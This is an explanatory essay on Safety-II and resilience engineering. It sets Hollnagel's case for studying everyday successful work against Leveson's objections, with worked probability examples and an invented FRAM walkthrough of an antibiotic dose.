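# Safety-II and resilience engineering: learning from what goes right as well as from failure

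## What failure-focused safety is, and how Safety-II arose against it

Safety-II is an approach to safety management that the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, of the University of Southern Denmark, set out in publications between 2013 and 2015. He defined safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so an organisation becomes safer as more of its everyday work goes right. Under this definition, ordinary successful work is worth studying as well as accidents. The approach belongs to resilience engineering, a research field that took shape in the 2000s and examines how systems of people and technology adapt to expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel presented Safety-II as an alternative to the view he thought most industries already held, which he named Safety-I. Much of the literature on Safety-II compares the two.

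### Safety as the absence of accidents

People ordinarily call a journey or a hospital safe when nobody comes to harm. The American National Standards Institute similarly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (Hollnagel, 2016, *Resilience Engineering*). *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), named this kind of definition Safety-I. Under Safety-I, safety is a state in which as few things as possible go wrong, and its natural measure is a count of accidents, incidents and near misses.

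The method that goes with this definition is "find and fix". After an accident, someone looks for the part that failed (a machine, a procedure, a worker, a department) and removes the cause or puts a barrier between it and the harm. The method can also start before any accident, when someone identifies a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to a loss, and eliminates or contains it. Managers may also try to hold work in its normal state by insisting that workers follow procedures and by reducing variation between workers and from day to day. Afterwards they check whether the number of hospital infections or medication errors has gone down, and they take any fall as proof that the effort worked.

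Root-cause analysis, the best-known tool for the first of these jobs, traces a bad outcome back to the causes whose removal should prevent a repeat. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), an earlier white paper that Hollnagel and three colleagues wrote for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, illustrates the procedure with a fishbone diagram of a car crash. The crash sits at the head of the fish, and the bones stand for the weather, the road, the driver and the vehicle. The investigator follows each bone and finds heavy rain, an unmade road, a sleepy driver and worn tyres. They can then ask why the tyres were worn, and why again, until they reach something that looks like a root cause or, in the white paper's words, "run out of time and money". Part of the appeal is that the diagram suggests remedies, such as replacing the tyres or surfacing the road.

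Any such investigation relies on some model of how accidents happen. In the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich published in 1931, each event causes the next, like a row of falling dominoes, and the last one is the injury. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up.

Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that the method and the models depend on three assumptions, and they reject all three for modern workplaces.

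One assumption of Safety-I is that systems are decomposable. Engineers build a CT scanner by putting parts together, and they can often understand a broken one by taking it apart. Safety-I treats hospitals the same way, so investigators divide them into departments, roles, tasks and events on a timeline. The white paper accepts that this approach has had some success with equipment, such as medical devices that fail during an operation. But it denies that anyone can usefully take apart an intensive care unit or an emergency department, where what one person does depends from minute to minute on what the others are doing.

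Failure-focused safety also assumes that parts are bimodal, meaning they either work or fail. This is a fair description of a valve. In the Safety-II view, though, people and organisations perform sometimes better and sometimes worse without ever failing completely, and they cannot be replaced the way a technician replaces a component. Marking a nurse's shift as "functioning" or "malfunctioning" would leave out most of what happened in it.

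The remaining assumption is that every bad outcome has a cause that somebody can find. Hollnagel calls this the causality credo. As he sets it out in his 2016 article, bad outcomes happen because something has gone wrong, and with enough evidence investigators can discover what it was and remove or neutralise it. On this view, all accidents are preventable, which is the thinking behind corporate targets of zero accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that causes come before consequences, but dispute that an investigator can always find them afterwards. Some of the conditions that produce an accident last only an afternoon, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between neighbouring departments over resources. These have gone by the time the investigation begins, so the investigator has to infer them and has nothing left to eliminate. Hollnagel and colleagues call such outcomes "emergent",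 meaning that nobody can explain them by taking the system apart and following causes through the pieces.

Safety practice relies on these assumptions to different degrees. An investigator who recommends new tyres has to believe that worn tyres make crashes more likely, but not that all accidents are preventable. The full causality credo therefore describes zero-harm slogans better than everyday investigation. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* also concedes that most adverse events are still relatively simple, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, and that familiar methods will do for these. Its case concerns the remainder, which it describes as growing, though it does not estimate how large that remainder is.

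### How the alternative took shape

Hollnagel describes the history of safety as a series of changes in the causes people were willing to accept. For a long time they blamed technology. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, they accepted that sound machinery was not enough, and "human error" became the usual explanation. In 1986 the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl disaster turned attention to organisations and their safety culture. According to *Right Flight*, Darby's (2014) review for the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel's 2014 book divides this history into the ages of technology, human factors and safety management. Each time, investigators added a new type of cause but still reasoned backwards from effect to cause. Both white papers describe the result as an impasse and the main reason resilience engineering arose.

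According to Hollnagel's *Safety-II in Practice* (2018), the first recorded use of the term "resilience engineering" was in a presentation that David Woods, an American researcher on human work with automation, made for NASA in 2000. NASA was then considering how to manage risky missions better after a series of accidents in space exploration. In October 2004 fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for the first resilience engineering symposium. The Swedish civil aviation authority and the nuclear power inspectorate sponsored it, as Evans (2006) notes in *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the book that came out of the meeting. That book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, appeared in January 2006 with 21 papers, edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Hollnagel and Rigaud organised a second symposium in France the same year. Its *Proceedings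 of the second resilience engineering symposium* (Hollnagel and Rigaud, 2006) already drew the contrast that would later become Safety-I and Safety-II. It described conventional safety work as dominated by hindsight, tables of errors and probabilistic calculations of risk. Resilience engineers were instead to help organisations build robust but flexible processes and direct resources to problems early, despite pressure to produce.

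The definition of "resilience" broadened during these years. In the 2006 book it was the ability of an organisation to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. A few years later, researchers in the field had widened it to the ability to adjust before, during or after any change, and so to keep operating under both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel explains on his page *Resilience Engineering* that the early wording still contrasted a working system with a broken one and covered only threats. The later wording also covers everyday work, which brings it close to Safety-II. Hollnagel also divided resilient performance into the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn.

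The names Safety-I and Safety-II reached a wider readership in 2013. According to *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer in the magazine Safety+Health, Hollnagel published a paper that year called "A Tale of Two Safeties". EUROCONTROL issued its white paper for air traffic control the same year, and the book *Safety-I and Safety-II: The Past and Future of Safety Management* followed in 2014. The 2015 white paper for health care acknowledges the air traffic version as its inspiration and shares large parts of its text.

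Aviation and health care had different reasons to be interested in Safety-II. The EUROCONTROL paper opens with 2012 as aviation's safest year on record, with 75 accidents in some 37.5 million flights, or about one in every 500,000. The worry was that safety would have to improve as traffic kept growing. In health care, the US Institute of Medicine's 2000 report *To Err Is Human* had made patient safety a public cause, and President Clinton endorsed its goal of halving errors within five years. Fifteen years on, Hollnagel and colleagues judged progress "glacially slow". They estimated that between a few percent and 10 percent of hospital patients were harmed, depending on the method of counting, and thought this rate was roughly stable while the number of patients rose.

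The white paper attributes the slow progress to borrowed methods. When hospitals took up safety around 2000, they had few methods of their own, so they copied industry's, including root-cause analysis and the Swiss cheese model. These suited doctors, who expect a disease to have a cause they can diagnose and treat. According to the white paper, the methods dated from roughly 1965 to 1985, when plants were simpler and engineers could reasonably assume that procedures were complete and that designers had foreseen every contingency. Safety researchers outside medicine were already questioning the models when hospitals adopted them. The explanation is plausible, but progress would also have been slow if hospitals had used the older methods half-heartedly, or had investigated well and then failed to act on the findings. The white paper has no data to distinguish these explanations.

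### The two views side by side

Both white papers contain a table comparing Safety-I with Safety-II on five points. The version here paraphrases the 2015 table. "Performance variability" means the ordinary variation in how people do their work from one occasion to the next.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Bad outcomes are as rare as they can be. | Work succeeds as often as it can. |
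| Management principle | React when something happens, or when a risk looks unacceptable. | Act ahead of events by continually trying to anticipate them. |
| Role of people | People are mostly a liability or a hazard, and so a problem to fix. | People are a resource that gives the system its flexibility and resilience. |
| Accident investigation | Failures and malfunctions cause accidents, and the investigator's job is to identify them. | Things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. The investigator first learns how the work usually goes right, in order to explain why it occasionally goes wrong. |
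| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely the adverse outcomes are. | Understand when performance variability could become hard or impossible to monitor and control. |

The Safety-I entry on risk assessment comes from the white paper's executive summary because the printed table repeats the accident investigation entry in that cell, apparently by mistake.

The table draws some of the differences more sharply than the surrounding text does. It presents Safety-I as reactive, yet "find and fix" as described in the text includes looking for hazards before anything has happened, which most people would call proactive. In his 2014 book, Hollnagel wrote of making the number of "successful" outcomes as high as possible, while the 2015 white paper uses the word "acceptable". With either word, somebody has to decide which outcomes count. Despite the table's two columns, EUROCONTROL and the 2015 white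 paper both call the views complementary. In both accounts, organisations would keep many of their existing methods, perhaps with a different emphasis, and add new ones for examining work that goes well.

Resilience engineering is the research field, and Safety-II is Hollnagel's framing of safety within it. Other researchers in the field do not always use his terms. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "centralized control" and "guided adaptability". It lists Safety-II among several challenges to the dominant practice over the previous fifteen years, along with Safety Differently, the movement of safety researcher Sidney Dekker, a co-author of the paper. Human and Organizational Performance, which Todd Conklin has taught to industrial companies, is closely related to both Safety-II and Safety Differently. Hollnagel himself came to find the comparison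 with Safety-I confining, and on his own page he urges resilience engineers to stop defining their subject by what it is not.

"Safety-I" is a name that critics gave to a practice. The people whose work it describes had mostly thought of themselves as doing hazard analysis, accident investigation or compliance, and some of them reject the description. Leveson, who helped edit the 2006 book, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it hardly exists. Provan and his co-authors nevertheless find that safety professionals do work largely by central control. In their summary of earlier research, most of the profession's daily tasks consist of checking compliance, writing procedures, assessing risks and investigating accidents. They add that the older literature, whatever its theoretical faults, offered these professionals practical guidance for their daily work, and that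 the Safety-II literature had not yet offered anything equally practical.

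## The case for studying what goes right, and the objections to it

The same argument for studying ordinary successful work runs through both white papers and Hollnagel's 2014 book. In the version for health care, Hollnagel and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Work rarely goes wrong. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, the same work goes right 9,999 times out of 10,000, yet safety departments study the one failure and ignore the rest.
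2. Successes and failures come about in the same way. Whatever the outcome, people were adjusting their work to the conditions they met that day.
3. To explain a failure, an investigator therefore first has to understand how the work usually succeeds.
4. Organisations should choose what to learn from by how often it happens, not by how severe the consequences are.

They also argue that under Safety-I, a perfectly safe organisation would have nothing to count, so its managers could not show that their spending on safety had achieved anything. They say that if safety means that things go right, there is always plenty to count.

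Leveson disputed nearly every part of this argument in 2020. Leveson's shorter 2026 paper on health care, which has a similar title, contains most of the same objections.

### Whether anyone neglects the successes

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and Hollnagel and colleagues say the principle is the same for hospitals. But by their highest estimate, one patient in ten is harmed, which gives a hospital plenty of failures to learn from. The argument from rarity suits airlines, which have one accident in about 500,000 flights, much better than it suits the hospitals for which the 2015 paper was meant.

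Their complaint about attention is more persuasive. Regulators require detailed reports on accidents and incidents, and there are agencies, databases and conferences devoted to analysing them. No authority requires a report on work that went well. The only exceptions Hollnagel and colleagues can think of are audits and surveys that include strengths, and the occasional good-news review commissioned by a politician or chief executive. They give no figures for any of this.

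Leveson replies that Hollnagel is attacking a straw man. No hospital waits for an outbreak before sterilising its instruments, and she doubts that a purely reactive safety programme has ever existed outside a few backward companies. Safety engineers start from hazards. They agree with stakeholders on which losses a system must avoid, work out the scenarios that could lead to them, and change the design. Aircraft builders fit male and female connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Hospitals could likewise buy tubing for medicine, oxygen and nutrition with incompatible ends. She estimates that at least ninety percent of engineering already consists of making things go right.

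She has the better argument about the history, but she also concedes a good deal. In 2020 she wrote that much of the effort in health care had gone into investigation after the fact, and that workplace safety comes closest to what Hollnagel describes. She also agrees with one row of his table, that accident investigators usually look for a chain of failures with a root cause at its start, though she too rejects that model.

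Lawton (2018) made a narrower version of the complaint in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, a comment on an article that presented Safety-II as a new paradigm for patient safety. She argues that Safety-I began with a philosophy of systems thinking, which should not be dismissed just because hospitals have not always followed it. She answers Hollnagel's criticism of the theory but accepts much of his criticism of the practice.

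Prevention and the study of successful work are different activities, however. A hazard analyst reasons backwards from a harm that may never have happened, and can do so without watching anyone work. Leveson writes that if a valve is dangerous when open, the operator must close it after maintenance or an engineer must redesign the system, and that she does not need to know how the rest of the maintenance goes. So the long history of prevention does not show that engineers have studied how work usually succeeds.

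Her better evidence comes from aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and its analysts have used them to get cockpit designs changed before a similar error caused a crash. The analysts were learning from flights that did not end in disaster, but people file a report only when they notice a problem, so uneventful flights produce none.

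Steven Shorrock, who co-wrote EUROCONTROL's white paper, has met the same objection from practitioners. In *What Safety-II Isn't*, an article for Safety Differently, he writes that people say "we already do that" to protect a method they cherish, and that the method often turns out not to fit Safety-II, though it may still be useful. He gives no example. He may be right about some of these people, but Leveson can list what engineers do, and advocates of Safety-II need to respond to that list.

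### Whether success and failure happen in the same way

Most of the case for studying what goes right depends on a claim by Hollnagel and colleagues that instructions never fit the conditions of work exactly, so staff are always adjusting what they do. Usually the adjustments are good enough, but occasionally several of them combine badly and a patient is harmed. They call it a safe bet that, exceptional activities aside, whatever went wrong today has gone right many times before and will go right many times again. If so, an investigator who looks only at the day something went wrong will easily mistake an ordinary feature of the work for the cause.

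Leveson finds the claim that things go right and go wrong in the same way close to meaningless. She asks which "things" it refers to, since surgeons' mistakes are quite different from mistakes with medicines. Her main example is a driver who hits the car in front. The driver had braked in time on other days but did not on this one, so the two outcomes came about differently. Investigators already know why drivers usually stop and want to know why this one didn't. Hollnagel prefers to ask "what did not go right" instead of "what went wrong", but Leveson sees no difference between the two questions.

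This is convincing for brakes, because everyone involved knows how braking works. But a case from her own 2026 paper supports Hollnagel. A nurse did not give a patient a required drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed as a result. The nurse had never given that drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never done any harm. This operation was new to the hospital and did need the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug when handing over the patient, because there had been no need to mention it before. The electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought somebody else was doing so.

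The same thing happened three times before investigators examined it with Leveson's method. To explain the nurse's omission, they had to learn how handovers normally went and why the normal way had been good enough until then, which is very close to what Hollnagel recommends. If they had asked only what she did wrong, they would have found the omission and perhaps sent her for retraining. The case is also evidence, as Leveson argues, for redesigning procedures, records and responsibilities.

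The case also shows what the claim leaves out. The nurse did the same thing on the good days as on the bad one, but the operation had changed. Someone who studied the earlier handovers could have discovered that nobody checked who gave the drug, but not that the next type of operation would require that check. In his lecture slides *Managing Healthcare Safely*, Hollnagel (2021) borrows a comparison from Marit de Vos and asks whether anyone could understand a happy marriage by studying only divorces. Probably nobody could, but someone who studied only happy marriages would also have trouble explaining divorce.

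In their 2015 paper, Hollnagel and colleagues also accept that failures and malfunctions cause some adverse outcomes, and argue that only the others are best understood as combinations of ordinary variation. This exception makes the claim easier to believe, but investigators must then look for failures to find out which kind of accident they are investigating.

### Frequency against severity

Organisations have limited time for investigations, so they investigate the incidents with serious consequences and put off the rest indefinitely. Hollnagel and colleagues think this rests on an unspoken and mistaken assumption that worse accidents have more to teach. They accept that avoiding one large accident saves more money than avoiding one small one, but argue that small events are easier to understand and change, and may cost more in total. Hollnagel adds in his 2021 slides that lessons from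 severe cases are difficult to verify because those cases are few and unlike each other. Frequent events resemble one another, so an organisation that changes something soon finds out whether the change helped.

This last point seems to be the best reason for the advice. A ward that reorganises its handovers can see within weeks whether they have improved, but if it makes changes after a rare catastrophe, it may wait decades for evidence that they worked.

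The argument from accumulated cost is weaker, because it depends on how often each kind of incident happens and how much it costs. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 minor incidents a year that cost 100 dollars each, and a serious accident once in ten years. The minor incidents cost 100,000 dollars a year. If the serious accident costs 500,000 dollars, it averages 50,000 a year, half as much as the minor incidents. If it costs 5 million, it averages 500,000 a year, five times as much as the minor incidents, although they are 10,000 times as frequent. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves cite severe accidents to justify spending on safety. Their examples are Betsy Lehman, a cancer patient who died after receiving four times the prescribed dose of a chemotherapy drug, and Willie King, whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg. They write that almost any investment in safety is worthwhile compared with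 the cost of such accidents.

Leveson attributes Hollnagel's advice to study frequent events to the accident pyramid, H. W. Heinrich's hypothesis from the 1930s that serious workplace accidents stand in a regular ratio to minor incidents. If the ratio held and the causes were shared, reducing minor incidents would reduce serious accidents. Citing work by Amalberti, she argues that Heinrich's ratios do not carry over to complex systems, where accidents often have quite different causes from incidents. Her attribution does not fit the 2015 white paper, which defends the advice without mentioning the pyramid. But her objection still applies, because studying frequent events in order to prevent catastrophes assumes that the two have something in common.

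Successes and failures sometimes have little in common. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm and did not slow down in time. The pilots tried to use reverse thrust, but the software blocked it because the signs it used to detect a landing were absent in those unusual conditions. Engineers had added the block to stop pilots from reversing the engines in mid-air. The software worked as intended on ordinary landings, and an observer could have watched thousands of them without learning of the danger.

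The white paper's insistence that Safety-I and Safety-II are complementary helps answer the objection, because an organisation that keeps its accident investigations and hazard analyses can study both the Warsaw landing and the ordinary ones. But this reply also gives up the fourth step as Hollnagel and colleagues state it, because frequency becomes an additional reason to study something and no longer replaces severity. They tell readers to learn from what works "as well as" from what fails, but in the epilogue they recommend learning from frequent events "instead of" severe ones. Leveson complains that the 2014 book spends two hundred pages attacking existing practice and then tells readers to carry on with it anyway. She also quotes Hollnagel's later *Safety-II in Practice*, where he wants efforts to ensure that everything goes well to replace efforts to prevent things from going wrong.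 Only the "as well as" version is defensible given her examples.

### What counts as going right

Leveson's strongest objection is that nobody can study or count successes without knowing which things have gone right. More goes right in a hospital when more patients enjoy their meals, but that does not make them safer. If the hospital raises its profits by employing fewer staff, more goes right for its owners, but its patients are probably in greater danger. Her main example is a chemical plant, which can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste than before. She accuses Hollnagel of treating right and wrong as a duality, in which more of one must mean less of the other.

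She applies this to a sentence in Hollnagel's 2014 book that ranks things going right above things not going wrong. If "going right" means that there is no accident, the sentence compares the absence of accidents with itself. If it means that the plant meets its quota, the sentence ranks production above avoiding pollution. She does not think Hollnagel intends the second meaning, but any manager who wants to could read it that way.

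Hollnagel's later wording is better. In his 2021 slides he writes that as much as possible should go "as needed and intended", and that nothing can go well and fail at the same time. By this standard the polluting plant did not go well, because nobody needed or intended the pollution. This answers the example, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count. For safety, that means listing losses and the hazards that lead to them, which is where Leveson begins. In 2020 she had also objected to "acceptable" and "intended" because they depend on who is judging. For example, an airline's chief executive may accept late flights that save fuel when the passengers do not.

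The other reply is to welcome the breadth. In an article for Safety Differently, Shorrock says that Safety-II is really about effectiveness, and that managers find this easier to support than constant talk of disasters. In his slides, Hollnagel recommends looking at safety, quality, reliability and resilience together, arguing that no single criterion is enough. Leveson also wants designers to weigh such properties against each other. But a designer can weigh safety against output only after separating the two, and a general total of things that went right combines them.

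Counting such a total also causes trouble for the measurement argument. Hollnagel and colleagues write that the more acceptable outcomes there are, the higher the level of safety. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients in one year and harms 5 percent of them, 9,500 come through unharmed. If it treats 20,000 the next year and harms 8 percent, 18,400 come through unharmed. By their rule the hospital has become nearly twice as safe, although it harmed 1,600 people instead of 500. Percentages avoid this, since the share that goes right falls from 95 to 92, but they give the same information as a harm rate that rises from 5 to 8. They also don't help a very safe organisation show progress, since halving a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 raises the success rate only from 99.99 to 99.995 percent.

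Hollnagel's distrust of failure counts is nevertheless reasonable, and one of Leveson's own examples supports it. Government agencies and insurers in some industries rewarded groups that had the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups hid minor events, so nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased. Leveson proposes that engineers stop counting and instead show how a system's design and operation eliminate or control each hazard. With accidental nuclear detonations, for example, she says it would be useless to claim that one was safer than two. She grants that it is still hard to persuade people to pay for safety when nothing happens. A list of controlled hazards may persuade a regulator, but it is probably less persuasive to a finance director.

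### What a clean record can show

Much of Leveson's case against learning from success is that success makes people overconfident, which in her view causes most major accidents. When nothing bad happens for a long time, people come to believe that the risk has fallen, although it is the same as before, and they may then behave in ways that increase it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with gradual changes in how operators used it, gave one of them a massive overdose. Work that ends well can also contain hazards. A patient may receive the wrong medicine without harm, and staff who skip a step in a procedure may take the absence of harm as evidence that the step was unnecessary.

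Simple probability shows how little a run of successes proves. Let p be the chance of failure in a single run, and suppose that this chance is the same every time and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

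Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rates that the record excludes |
|---|---|
| 100 | above about 3 in 100 |
| 500 | above about 6 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | above about 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | above about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 million | above about 1 in 500,000 |

In Hollnagel's example the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A system with that rate has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, and a system three times as dangerous has about a 5 percent chance. A clinic that had used a machine like the Therac-25 for 500 treatments without incident could not rule out an injury rate of one patient in 200. An operator would need about 1.5 million flights without an accident to show, from that record alone, that it matched the airlines' 2012 accident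 rate.

These are also the favourable cases, because they assume that every run is an equally good test. Suppose the danger arises only in conditions that occur once in 1,000 runs. Then 10,000 runs include about ten real tests, and ten successes in a row exclude only failure rates above 26 percent in those conditions. If the conditions have never occurred, the record provides no evidence about them. Leveson mentions the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in the Ariane 5. It had operated safely in the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the unit contributed to the loss of the new rocket on its first launch.

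When failures are rare, counting them is not much more informative than counting successes. One failure in 10,000 runs is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 in 10,000. This uncertainty undermines inferences from success to safety, but it also supports Hollnagel's complaint that an organisation that waits for rare failures will have little evidence to learn from.

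Watching how successes happen can reveal much more than counting them, because the events that precede a failure are usually more common than the failure. Suppose nurses pick up the wrong syringe once in every 100 doses, and a colleague who checks the dose misses one in 100 of these errors. The wrong drug then reaches a patient once in 10,000 doses. Over 1,000 doses there is a 90 percent chance that no patient receives the wrong drug, in which case a count of outcomes would show 1,000 successes. Someone who watched those doses would probably see about ten wrong syringes and see the colleague catch them. They would learn that the error is common and that the good record depends on the check. If a manager who knew only the outcomes dropped the check to save time, patients would get the wrong drug a hundred times as often.

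The observer might also learn why it happens, for example that two drugs come in similar packaging. They might notice that on short-staffed nights the nurses make more errors and the colleague has less time to check, so multiplying the two rates would understate the danger. A count of doses that went right would show none of this. Few outcome studies have tested whether such observation leads to fewer accidents, but the reason for expecting it to help is fairly clear.

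Studying what goes right works only if the observer recognises a wrong syringe as a hazard even when the dose ends well. Someone collecting examples of good practice could record such doses as successes, or perhaps as excellent teamwork. Hollnagel and colleagues warn readers to stay alert to the possibility of failure and to guard against confirmation bias and undue optimism, and they attribute many adverse outcomes to shortcuts that accumulate where supervision or hazard identification is poor. They are therefore not recommending complacency, but they give no procedure for telling a safe success from a lucky one. To do that, an observer needs a way to identify dangers that does not depend on the outcome, such as Leveson's hazard analysis.

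Shorrock rejects the idea that Safety-II looks only at the positive. In his article, it covers everything from exceptionally good performance through routine work to near misses and disasters, and in *How To Do Safety-II* he describes the need to understand "all outcomes – wanted and unwanted". This answers the charge that Safety-II would have people learn from success alone, and it matches the white paper's main message. Safety-II therefore still has to study accidents. For example, people can learn from the wrong syringes by comparing the nights when the check caught them with the night when it did not.

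Leveson concedes that people can learn something when nothing goes wrong. But she considers this learning weak compared with learning from failure or from well-designed experiments, and she thinks people will draw the wrong lessons unless they understand the system completely, which they rarely do. The syringe example suggests that this is too strict. An observer who knows that a wrong syringe is dangerous can see that the check is catching errors without understanding the whole hospital. For a danger that no one has yet met, such as the new operation or the Ariane 5's trajectory, she is right that watching past work is not enough, and someone has to reason about what could happen before it does.

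## How ordinary adjustments produce both success and failure

The claim that successes and failures come about in the same way depends on an explanation of why work varies. Hollnagel argues that people vary their work mainly to cope with conditions that nobody could specify in advance. He used this idea to build a method for mapping how small variations combine, and Italian researchers have since made the method quantitative.

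### Why people adjust their work

In his lecture slides *The changing nature of safety*, Hollnagel (2010) distinguishes tractable from intractable systems. A tractable system is one that people understand, can describe with few details, and can finish describing before it changes. People only partly understand an intractable system, and it changes while they are still describing it. Instructions for intractable work therefore always leave something out.

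Instructions can also be too long to follow. Hollnagel and colleagues mention clinical guidelines for common complaints such as headache and asthma that are fifty pages or longer. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for every such patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Some publicly funded health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force, so staff have to decide which ones matter at any given moment.

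People at work adjust what they do without enough time or information to find the ideal answer, so Hollnagel calls these adjustments approximate. Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe such adjustments in emergency departments, where work instructions assume enough capacity for the patients who arrive. When there isn't enough, doctors order tests early, move between patients while they wait for results, and use an assessment unit as extra space. These habits keep patients moving on most days, but they can also go wrong, for example when a doctor orders a test before learning something that would have changed the choice of test.

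Hollnagel devoted a book in 2009 to one such adjustment, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Thoroughness is the time people spend recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it, and efficiency is the time they spend doing it. According to his slides, people who spend too long on thoroughness may have too little time left to act, and may neglect waiting tasks or miss new events. People who favour efficiency too much may act on poor preparation, overlook a precondition, or see only the results they expect. Nobody can maximise both at once, and an activity needs a minimum of each to succeed.

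The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness explains why people are praised for a habit one day and blamed for it another. A nurse who glances at a familiar label instead of studying it gets the medicines out on time, and colleagues see this as competence until the label is wrong. But the principle is easy to apply after the event, when anyone can say that the person was too hasty. Hollnagel advises people choosing beforehand to favour thoroughness when safety and quality matter most and efficiency when output does. This is not much help to someone giving an urgent drug, because delay and haste are both dangerous.

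### Failed parts and coinciding variations

Some bad outcomes are caused by a broken part. If a drip stops because the pump's battery is flat, an investigator can trace the problem to the battery and replace it. Hollnagel and colleagues call such outcomes resultant. They call an outcome emergent when several variations coincide and produce harm that none would have produced alone. People can still explain an emergent outcome, but they have to describe how the activities combined that day.

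Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance. Small pushes on a swing build up to a large movement if they come at the right moments. Similarly, ordinary variations in several activities can reinforce each other until the result is far outside what anyone expected. The analogy is loose because a hospital has no natural frequency, and "resonance" here means little more than variations that make each other worse.

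The slides illustrate this with an aircraft's jackscrew, a threaded rod that moves the horizontal part of the tail. Mechanics with a heavy workload grease the screw, measure how much play has developed in the thread, and replace the screw if there is too much. Someone else approves the intervals between these jobs. If the greasing is a little thin, the intervals a little long and the measurement a little generous, the thread could wear out even though everyone did roughly what they usually do.

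A worn-out thread is also a failed part, however. An investigator who looks no further than the thread will call the accident resultant, and one who asks how the thread wore out will probably call it emergent. The distinction therefore seems to describe the explanation more than the accident. It is still useful, because the first investigator will recommend a new screw and leave the greasing and the intervals unchanged.

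### Mapping one antibiotic dose

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is Hollnagel's procedure for mapping such combinations. He first published it in 2004 as an accident model and later changed the name to "analysis method", which kept the acronym. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-authored, recounts this history and covers more than 1,700 documents.

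Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, point out that people's work doesn't vary purely by chance, because they use recognisable short cuts and rules of thumb. The method depends on this regularity, which lets an analyst learn the short cuts and rules and work out where they might interact.

The analyst first decides whether to investigate a past event or assess a risk, then follows the method's four steps. An invented example illustrates these steps. At 17:00 a doctor decides that a patient with an infection needs an intravenous antibiotic. The hospital wants the first dose to start within an hour.

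**Identifying the functions.** A function is an activity that people, machines or organisations carry out to produce a certain outcome. The four functions here are ordering the antibiotic, dispensing it, checking it and giving it. The analyst describes how staff actually carry out each one, which may differ from the written procedure. Each function has up to six aspects, which analysts draw at the corners of a hexagon.

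| Aspect | Meaning | For "give the antibiotic" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The checked bag |
| Output | The result | The antibiotic running into the patient's vein |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | A free line into the vein |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A nurse, a pump, tubing |
| Control | What regulates the function | The doctor's order, with its dose and rate |
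| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | Start by 18:00 |

Unlike an input, a precondition does not start an activity. A free line does not prompt a nurse to give the antibiotic, but when the bag arrives, the nurse can't begin unless the line is free.

The analyst then joins the hexagons wherever one function's output is an aspect of another. The doctor's order is the input to dispensing, and also the control for checking and giving, because the nurses compare the bag with it. The map can also include background functions, such as the porters' rounds, the laboratory's blood tests and the nurses' shift handover. The analyst does not study these in detail, so each needs only one input or output.

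In the simpler version of FRAM, an output can vary in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and in precision (precise, acceptable, imprecise or wrong). People who receive an acceptable output have to adjust a little, those who receive an imprecise one have to adjust more, and those who receive a wrong one have to improvise. Hollnagel's 2012 book on the method also has a longer list of ways an output can vary, including speed, duration and sequence.

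In this example, doctors usually enter an order within five or ten minutes of deciding on it, but sometimes take fifteen. The pharmacy takes about twenty minutes to prepare a bag. Porters leave the pharmacy every half hour and take ten minutes to reach the ward. Two nurses then check the bag together, which takes five minutes when both are free.

**Tracing how variation passes from function to function.** The analyst now follows the map through a particular set of conditions. In FRAM this is an "instantiation" of the model. Two afternoons on the same ward might go like this:

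| | Usual afternoon | Bad afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor enters the order | 17:05 | 17:15 |
| Pharmacy has the bag ready | 17:25 | 17:35 |
| Porter leaves the pharmacy | 17:30 | 18:00 |
| Bag reaches the ward | 17:40 | 18:10 |
| Nurses finish the check | 17:45 | 18:35 |
| Infusion starts | 17:50 | 18:50 |

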